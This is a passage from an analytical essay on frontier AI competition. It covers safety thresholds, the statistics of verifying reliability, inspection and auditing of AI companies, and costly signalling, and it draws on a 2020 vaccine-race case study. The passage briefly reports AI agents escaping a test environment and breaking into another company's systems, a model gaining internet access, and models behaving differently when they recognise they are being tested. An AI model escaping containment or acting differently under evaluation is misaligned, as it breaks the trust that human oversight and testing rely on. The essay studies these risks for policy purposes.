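| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
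| All close competitors can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row shows the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on a cautious developer. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but this leaves the decision to its own judgement. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals already impose a high risk, it has to publish its reasoning in a risk report, including a comparison with competitors and its efforts to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

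Anthropic's reason for the change goes further than the replacement argument, because it implies that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Anthropic expects that if careful developers did so, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The reasoning is stronger against leaving the race for good than against a short delay, since a company would lose much less influence by delaying.

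*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, objects that Anthropic is giving up firm commitments and will rely on arguments the company itself finds reasonable. The review also credits the original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with helping to bring the idea into law in California and New York. If that is right, one company's restraint changed what others did, an effect the replacement argument leaves out.

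Other companies also take their rivals into account. In early 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same period treated a model as a critical risk only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a capability attackers could already get elsewhere would not count. Later versions of both frameworks may differ. The xAI criteria described earlier are fixed scores for a model's answers and do not depend on what rivals release.

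These clauses show that companies want the freedom to lower their standards, but not that they have used it. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival releases a dangerous system, while Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead can lapse as soon as a rival is close to building one.

### Pausing without an agreement

In 2026, both companies also held back work while their rivals continued. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its development for two weeks. Its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had rated its unreleased model Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its framework committed it to pausing at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

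Anthropic did not follow. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios. Political pressure may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. TechSpot asked how much of a role a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had played.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The replacement argument is weak in a case like this, because a rival's decision to keep training does not make an escape from OpenAI's own computers any less harmful, and if the rival's model escaped too, there would be two incidents.

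At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

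Investors did not seem alarmed by the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs, especially since the company had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. But together with the pauses at OpenAI, the rise counts against the strongest form of the claim that slowing down alone is too damaging for any company. These delays all lasted weeks rather than years, so they reveal little about whether a company would give up its place in the race.

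### Calls for a common slowdown

Company leaders have mostly asked for longer delays only if everyone takes part. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could slow down alone.

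Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more willing for companies to act first. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". That would treat restraint by one company as a stopgap until an agreement was in place.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but that is far longer than either company has held back on its own.

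Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. This is the replacement argument applied to countries, and it raises the same questions about how soon they would build it and how dangerous their systems would be. Amodei also argues that a careful company can improve its rivals' behaviour. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says those companies then became more interested in it. This is the account of a chief executive with an interest in the conclusion, and Amodei acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the field. According to Nolan, some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to using AI models to build more capable successors.

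Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei's plan for a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition. Common rules could do that and still reduce the risk, so the objection is more about who writes the rules than whether to slow down.

Anthropic's proposals give a rough measure of how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to wait too. It wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Until such a law exists, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days.

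## Can verification keep the bars in place?

Verification can keep reliability bars in place if every developer would rather hold back together than race, and if each can catch the others cheating in time to respond. It helps much less when one developer openly prefers a lower bar. Testing can also confirm that a system meets a loose bar, but not a very strict one.

An inspector might want to know how reliable a system is, which bar its developer applies, or whether the developer has already deployed it, and each question needs different evidence. An inspector can use test results to judge reliability but not the bar, since a developer that would accept a 5% risk may happen to have a system with a 1% risk. To find out the bar, an inspector has to see how the company makes decisions, ideally including a decision to hold a system back. Deployment is obvious when a product goes on sale, but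 not when a company uses a new model internally.

### How much testing it takes

Suppose a system has the same failure probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure probability is lower than *p*. The number of clean trials an inspector needs is therefore

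$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when *p* is small. Equivalently, *n* clean trials give a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. Confirming the cautious developer's solo threshold of 1.67% takes about 180 clean trials, and confirming one in a million takes 3 million.

This test also rejects many systems that are good enough.

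| True failure probability | Chance of passing 180 trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.67% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 84% |

A system with a 0.5% failure probability is more than three times as reliable as the bar requires, but it would fail this test more than half the time. If inspectors allowed one failure and ran 285 trials instead, it would have a 58% chance of passing.

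It can also be hard to decide what counts as a trial. In the two-developer model, *p* is the chance that a whole deployment causes harm, so 180 trials would mean 180 separate deployments. Nobody can release an AI system 180 times to see how often it causes harm. Testers have to measure something smaller, such as how often a model gives a dangerous answer, and infer the risk of harm from that.

Cars are easier to test because every mile can count as a trial. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need

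$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to match human drivers on that measure.

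Waymo's driverless cars had covered roughly 275 million miles by mid-2026, but only because the company had already deployed them. For rare harms, the evidence that a system meets a strict bar may not exist until after the developer has decided to deploy it.

### Why very strict bars are out of reach

The problem is worse for software that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what an observer with no other knowledge can conclude from a long run without failures. After $t_0$ clean hours, the chance that the program will survive another *t* hours is

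$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but very little of that confidence then comes from the test.

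A good track record is a reason to expect a company's next system to succeed, but a weaker one than it looks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a company's first ten systems all succeed should put the chance that the next one succeeds at 11/12, or 92%. That leaves a chance of failure of about 8%, far more than any strict bar allows, even if the new system is no harder to build than the old ones.

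Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Testing can go faster than real use when a program handles few inputs. If the program handled one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a single copy would fall to 1.3 years. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

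Fixing faults as they appear does not keep the bars in place either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The testers found the most troublesome faults early and then spent longer and longer looking for rare ones. In terms of the two-developer model, *k* fell by more than 80% over this period, which would also loosen the developer's own threshold.

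Engineers who need very high reliability therefore also rely on simple designs, small changes to proven systems, and reviews of how a company works. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. An agreement between rivals that relies only on tests can enforce a limit of one in a hundred much more easily than one in a billion.

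All these calculations are valid only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers cannot use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. AI adds a new version of this problem, because a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists, among its limitations, the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. If so, extra trials of the same kind would only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

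### Does openness make rivals more careful?

Inspection can affect a race even when everyone follows the rules, because it reveals how close the rivals are. In the two-developer model with $W=0$, if an inspector shows that the rival is far from ready and will deploy at a rate of 0.1 a year rather than 0.4, the cautious developer's bar tightens from 5% to 2.9%. News that the rival is nearly ready would loosen it.

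Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the least risk when nobody knows anyone's capability, which seems to favour secrecy. But in their model the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states again have random capabilities and give up some performance for safety. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

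$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-md}},$$

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if $m=1$, 77% if $m=6$ and 98% if $m=20$.

One analysis compares races between states in which nobody knows any capability, each state privately knows its own, or all capabilities are public. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, because a state that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When capabilities are public, states that turn out to be far apart in capability compete less, while states that turn out to be close cut safety drastically.

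In most races the calming effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When the race is highly decisive, states that find they are nearly tied do so much damage that public knowledge becomes more dangerous. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, this change comes at $m=6$. If the better performer always wins, the formulas for this example give a 49% risk of disaster with either public or private knowledge, compared with 20% if nobody knows anything.

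Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races tend to be less decisive at the start, when nobody is sure what will work, and more decisive near the end. Openness would then be most useful early on. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They use the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to illustrate the danger of openness, because this public success by a close rival set off a race into space. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

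The states in this model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. When rivals can react, openness also lets each punish the other for breaking an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, firms see each other's progress immediately. In an extension, each firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can then race in secret for that long, and it keeps its lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

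The table comes from solving their condition with the same growth rates as in the earlier example of their main model.

| Annual hazard above the safety threshold | Longest period of secrecy at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 1% | Pacing cannot last |
| 2.1% | 8 months |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8 years |
| 5% | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. The periods are long because everything in this example changes slowly. If profits, hazards, safety research and impatience all moved ten times as fast, 3.5 years would become about four months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since they also show that it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race, however short the period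 of secrecy.

Revealing capabilities is most dangerous when the rivals are close, the race is decisive, and they have no agreement that the information could support. An inspector could reduce the danger by reporting whether each developer has kept to an agreement, but not how capable its systems are.

### What inspectors learn besides

Inspections tend to reveal more than they are meant to. Someone who counts a country's missiles also learns where they are, which would help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to be close enough to catch cheating but not so close that it threatens the inspected state's security, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. They find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the interwar arms races and in the Cold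 War.

The game by Abraham and colleagues illustrates how little room there may be for inspections that deter cheating without revealing too much. When acceleration costs each country 1, both countries get 6 if they hold back and 5 if they race. A country that secretly accelerates alone gets 7. Suppose its rival has a probability *q* of discovering this in time to accelerate too, which would reduce the cheat's payoff to 5. The expected payoff from cheating is then $7-2q$, so both countries hold back only if *q* is at least 50%. But each country gains only 1 from the agreement compared with racing, so if inspections with a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time reveal secrets worth more than 1 to each country, both are better off without the agreement.

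Software makes this trade-off worse. A tank that passes inspection today will probably be unchanged next month, but a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards as soon as the inspector leaves. Even an honest change can invalidate a test result. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, so testers need a long new run without failures before they can trust the program as much as before. To keep up, inspectors would need nearly constant access, which would also let them see much of the company's research.

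Several recent proposals are designed to confirm that a developer is following a rule while revealing as little else as possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices that monitor the chips, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. An inspector who doubts one source could check it against the others. However, much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat it.

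*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes chips that could either report whether their owner is keeping to an agreement or enforce it automatically. Such chips might solve the problem of software being changed after inspection, because they could block unapproved versions. They would still not show how reliable the approved version is.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a plan from the AI Futures Project that deals with reliability more directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would set a maximum, replacing the companies' separate bars with a common one. In the project's worked example, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, but these figures are judgements rather than measurements. The assessors would face the statistical problem described above,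 because they couldn't observe enough catastrophes or near misses to check their estimates.

### Outside checks on AI companies in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has done some of the closest outside checks so far. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Internal use is the kind of deployment that outsiders would otherwise find hardest to see. METR published the assessment as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

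METR has also checked Anthropic's arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

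This was a fairly light review. The reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, although it did neither. The internal version included examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR received much greater access for its next assessment and ran into the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that the redactions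 existed and describe many of them in general terms. Outsiders, including Anthropic's rivals, still can't repeat the analysis, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

A bar that the company wrote for itself also proved difficult to verify. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. If experts with the same private evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rival could reasonably suspect cheating where there was only a difference of opinion. Thresholds may also change between inspections. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing biological and chemical weapons.

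Outside checks will soon cover more companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and on 3 December 2026 they agreed on its first deadlines with the government's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the January deadlines also include reviews by company boards.

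These steps could give six rivals more comparable evidence about each other. How much they learn will depend on what the auditors can see and publish, and on whether the companies can choose lenient auditors. An auditor can check that a company follows its own controls without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the deadlines sets a common limit on the chance of harm.

### When checking changes the outcome

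Verification is most useful when rivals want the same thing but don't trust each other. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, if acceleration lowers each country's payoff by 3, a country that is at least 67% sure of its rival's restraint does better by holding back. Inspectors then only have to make each side that confident, which doesn't require catching every violation or threatening punishment. If acceleration lowers the payoff by 1, each side is tempted to cheat, so inspectors also have to discover cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

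The result is different when a rival would choose a lower bar even without competition. Suppose an agreement binds the less cautious rival in the two-developer model to its solo threshold of 4.17%, inspectors confirm that it complies, and the two systems are always equally reliable. If deploying second is worth nothing, the cautious developer does best by deploying just before both systems reach 4.17%. Because verification removes the uncertainty about when the rival will deploy, this is stricter than the 5% the cautious developer would otherwise accept, but it is still much looser than the 1.67% it would choose alone.

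The cautious developer would stay at 1.67% only if the rival accepted that bar too. The rival might lose little by doing so. If it had the market to itself, waiting until its system reached 1.67% would reduce its payoff from 0.83 to 0.78. A law or a payment could make up the difference, and inspectors could then check that both sides complied. But inspectors couldn't determine whether 1.67% is the better bar for everyone else.

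A breach also has to have consequences. In these models, the consequence is that the other side starts racing, which harms both sides and possibly everyone else. A fine or a ban on deployment could deter cheating without starting a race. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing its deadlines, so for now a company that did badly in an audit would mainly have to worry about how customers, investors and rivals reacted.

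## Can a developer convince its rivals that it will hold its bar?

A developer can convince its rivals that it will hold its bar if breaking its word would hurt it more than help it, or if it takes a step that would be too damaging for a developer planning to rush. An announcement alone is not enough, because a developer planning to rush would announce the same thing. A convincing promise can also backfire, because a rival that learns it has more time may use that time to win the race rather than to test more.

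### Telling cautious and reckless developers apart

A *costly signal* is an act that shows a developer's intentions because a developer with other intentions wouldn't find it worthwhile. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the logic for employers who can't tell how productive an applicant is. In one example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the effort of getting that much education is equivalent to between 1 and 2 in pay for the less productive workers, only the more productive workers will get it. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

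A delay can work in the same way. Suppose a cautious developer loses 2 for each month it delays, a reckless one loses 5, and either gains 12 if rivals believe it. The cautious developer benefits from any delay shorter than 12/2 = 6 months, and the reckless one from any delay shorter than 12/5 = 2.4 months. Rivals can therefore tell them apart by a delay of between 2.4 and 6 months. A three-month delay, for example, would leave the cautious developer 6 better off and the reckless one 3 worse off. Rivals could not tell them apart by a one-month delay, because both would benefit from waiting that long.

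In the two-developer model, the less cautious developer loses more from delay because it gains less from further testing. For example, if a system has a 3% failure probability, the rival deploys at a rate of 0.4 a year, and second place is worth nothing, the cautious developer initially loses 0.20 a year by waiting and the less cautious one loses 0.38. But a developer can also lose little from delay for reasons unrelated to caution. If its product isn't finished, it loses nothing by promising to wait, so its rivals should learn nothing from the promise.

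Spence also shows that signalling can be wasteful. A five-month delay separates the two developers no better than a three-month one, but it leaves the cautious developer 4 worse off and makes anyone the system would help wait longer. But if rivals expect five months, a three-month delay will not convince them.

In this example, a delay no longer distinguishes the two developers if the reckless one values being believed much more than the cautious one does, perhaps because it plans to deploy while its rivals hold back. If being believed is worth 40 to the reckless developer, it will accept a delay of up to eight months. The cautious developer will accept at most six, so the reckless one can match any delay it offers.

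In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that the United States would face this credibility problem if it tried to reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the technology offers a large enough advantage, it can be worthwhile for an aggressive state to feign restraint until it has the technology and then break its word. Intentions can also change when leaders do, so a signal that was honest when sent may later become false. They are more hopeful about cases where adversaries are unsure what the United States can do or wants to do, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent a war.

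### Paying now or paying for a breach

A developer loses something by delaying, whether or not it later keeps its promise. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this *sinking costs* and contrasts it with *tying hands*, which means accepting a penalty that applies only if one breaks a commitment. Suppose a developer signs a contract to pay 13 if it deploys below its stated bar. Bluffing would then gain it 12 but require it to pay 13, while keeping to its bar would leave it with nothing to pay.

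Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. The risk for a developer that ties its hands is being stuck with a bar that turns out to be too strict.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies all four to AI.

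| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | Public commitments to test models |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems and data-centre chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them by keeping its promise | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

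Quek tested how credible people found each kind of signal. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible than a free statement only when the costs were high, but reducible costs did so even when they were low. The collateral that Tan proposes, which a developer would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate, is a reducible cost.

An expensive act is a weaker signal if it also helps the sender to win. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money but also improves a state's chances in a war, and shows that this makes bluffing possible. Similarly, a developer that pauses to improve its security and testing may end up with a product that sells better, so a reckless developer might pause for the sales alone.

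### What the rival does if it believes the promise

In the two-developer model, a believable promise to wait reduces *h*, the rate at which the rival expects to be beaten. The table shows how the less cautious rival (*L* = 3) responds if the promise reduces *h* to zero. A larger percentage means a lower bar.

| The rival's situation | Bar before the promise | Bar after it |
|---|---|---|
| Fears being beaten: *h* = 0.4, *W* = 0 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
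| Would be glad to come second: *h* = 0.4, *W* = 0.9 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Hardly fears being beaten, but the promise doubles its prize: *h* = 0.05, *W* = 0 | 5.8% | 6.7% |

If a developer convincingly promises to hold its bar, a rival that was rushing out of fear raises its own bar a great deal. A rival that was waiting for the other developer to go first no longer has a reason to wait, so it lowers its bar slightly. A rival that was never very worried mainly learns that it will have the market to itself for longer, and it lowers its bar because deploying first is now worth more.

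The effect of a promise therefore depends on how much the rival feared being beaten (*h*), what it expected from second place (*W*), and how much the promise adds to its prize (*v*). A promise that removes this fear without changing the prize can only return the rival to its solo threshold, which is still 2.5 times as permissive as the cautious developer's.

The wording of the promise also matters. If a developer promises to wait until 1 June, *h* is zero only until then, so a rival that fears being beaten has a reason to deploy in late May.

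### Three ways to promise

A developer can promise to hold its bar whatever happens, promise to hold it as long as its rivals hold theirs, or publish evidence that its system meets the bar. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, when acceleration lowers each country's payoff by 1, a country does best by accelerating if its rival has promised unconditionally to hold back. A conditional promise removes that incentive, as long as each side can see a breach in time to respond.

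When acceleration costs 3, an unconditional promise is enough, and it has the advantage that nobody can argue about whether a condition still holds.

An unconditional promise can reduce the danger even when a rival exploits it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with an enmity of 0.5 values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. With a lead of 0.2, it accepts a 60% chance of disaster to stay ahead of one other team. If the leader binds itself to full safety instead, the other team overtakes it with a safety level of just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff remains 0.40 because a safe outcome is about twice as likely.

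The weakness of an unconditional promise is that its maker can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its original commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

An Anthropic board member contrasted the more flexible new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The original policy was not very binding either, since it was a voluntary document that Anthropic could rewrite. The main penalty for rewriting it was damage to Anthropic's reputation, and other companies' reputations may have suffered too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that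 some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Governments also dislike binding promises. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoided tying their hands during the Cold War and since, so that they could stay out of the wrong war. If Reiter is right, rivals should expect most promises to leave their makers a way out.

Conditional promises have a different weakness, because a single breach can release everyone. If nine companies each have an independent 5% chance of breaking such a promise, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. Companies can also disagree about who broke the promise first, and the conditional clauses in AI companies' policies mostly leave that judgement to each company.

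A developer that publishes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, needs less trust from its rivals. A convincing safety case should be harder to write for a dangerous system than for a safe one, as Spence's theory requires of a credible signal. That difference disappears if readers can't check the evidence, and companies withhold much of it to protect their secrets. A safety case also covers only one system, so it gives rivals little evidence of how the developer will treat the next. Publishing one may even make rivals hurry, because it shows them how close the developer is to deployment.

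### AI companies' signals since 2023

One case study in CSET's brief looked at how companies signal when they release language models. It treated Anthropic's early restraint as a costly signal, because the company had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The delay did not stop the race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 while Anthropic was still waiting.

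Since then, Anthropic has weakened its written promise. Six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, it published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. By Spence's test, this is better evidence of caution than the old promise was, because the company gave up sales that a less careful developer would have wanted. The evidence is still ambiguous, since the company may have had commercial reasons for starting with a few partners. OpenAI did not withhold GPT-5.5 in the same way.

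### The vaccine race of 2020

The race for a Covid-19 vaccine is a better test of whether rivals can keep a promise under pressure. On 11 August 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V. Rudnitsky (2020), in *Vladimir Putin says his daughter has received Russia’s first approved COVID-19 vaccine*, called the announcement a propaganda coup in a global race. The vaccine had been in clinical trials for less than two months, according to Akst, in *Russia Approves World’s First Coronavirus Vaccine*, and the large trial that would show whether it worked had not begun.

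Russia's plans were a little more careful than the headline suggested. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that the registration certificate put off general civilian use until 1 January 2021, although officials hoped to start vaccinating medical workers within weeks. Sputnik V later did well in its large trial, though some scientists outside Russia disputed the data, and nobody could have known the result in August.

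On 8 September, the chief executives of nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly pledged to apply for approval only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study" (Dyer, 2020). Russia had not waited for a large trial of this kind. The Wall Street Journal called the pledge an unusual joint move among rivals, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*. The companies were responding to public fears of a rushed vaccine, while President Donald Trump was calling for one before the election on 3 November.

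The pledge did not say how long companies should watch for side effects, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted at least half the people in a trial to have been observed for two months after their last dose. Mezher (2020), in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, reports that the FDA also wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe cases of Covid-19 among those who got a placebo. If 3,000 people show no sign of a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000.

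Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, explained that the most worrying reactions tend to appear within six weeks to two months. He described the rule as a balance between saving lives and learning about side effects (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). The World Health Organization had proposed a stricter bar that required more safety data. The FDA's rule also allowed some flexibility, since Marks said that a median of seven weeks would be acceptable.

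### Pressure on the regulator

The two-month rule made approval before the election almost impossible, and the White House delayed the rule. Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues report in *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (2020) that on 23 September Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to drop the rule. That evening Trump called it "a political move".

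An unnamed official gave Kaplan and colleagues a milder account, in which Meadows worried only that new rules mid-trial would confuse the companies. Hahn's later testimony makes that account less convincing. He told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the FDA had informed companies of the two-month requirement that summer, and that White House officials had objected to the 60-day wait. The subcommittee's Democratic majority wrote its 2022 report, but the report quotes emails and text messages from the time.

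On 6 October, without waiting for permission, the FDA put the requirement in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the full guidance the same day. Executives from Johnson & Johnson and Merck had helped by calling for its release, which the biotech industry's trade association had also publicly requested.

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied on 20 November, once their trial had reached the two-month mark. On 1 December, Meadows called Hahn to the White House. Gittleson, Faulders and Phelps (2020), in *FDA chief summoned to White House*, reported that Trump was frustrated with the agency's pace. On 2 December, Britain became the first Western country to authorise the vaccine, and Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to his office the same day.

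The FDA still held its planned meeting of outside advisers on 10 December. That evening, Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorise the vaccine. The next morning Trump publicly demanded that the FDA get the vaccines out "NOW", and, according to press reports, Meadows threatened Hahn's job if authorisation did not come that day. The FDA authorised the vaccine later that day.

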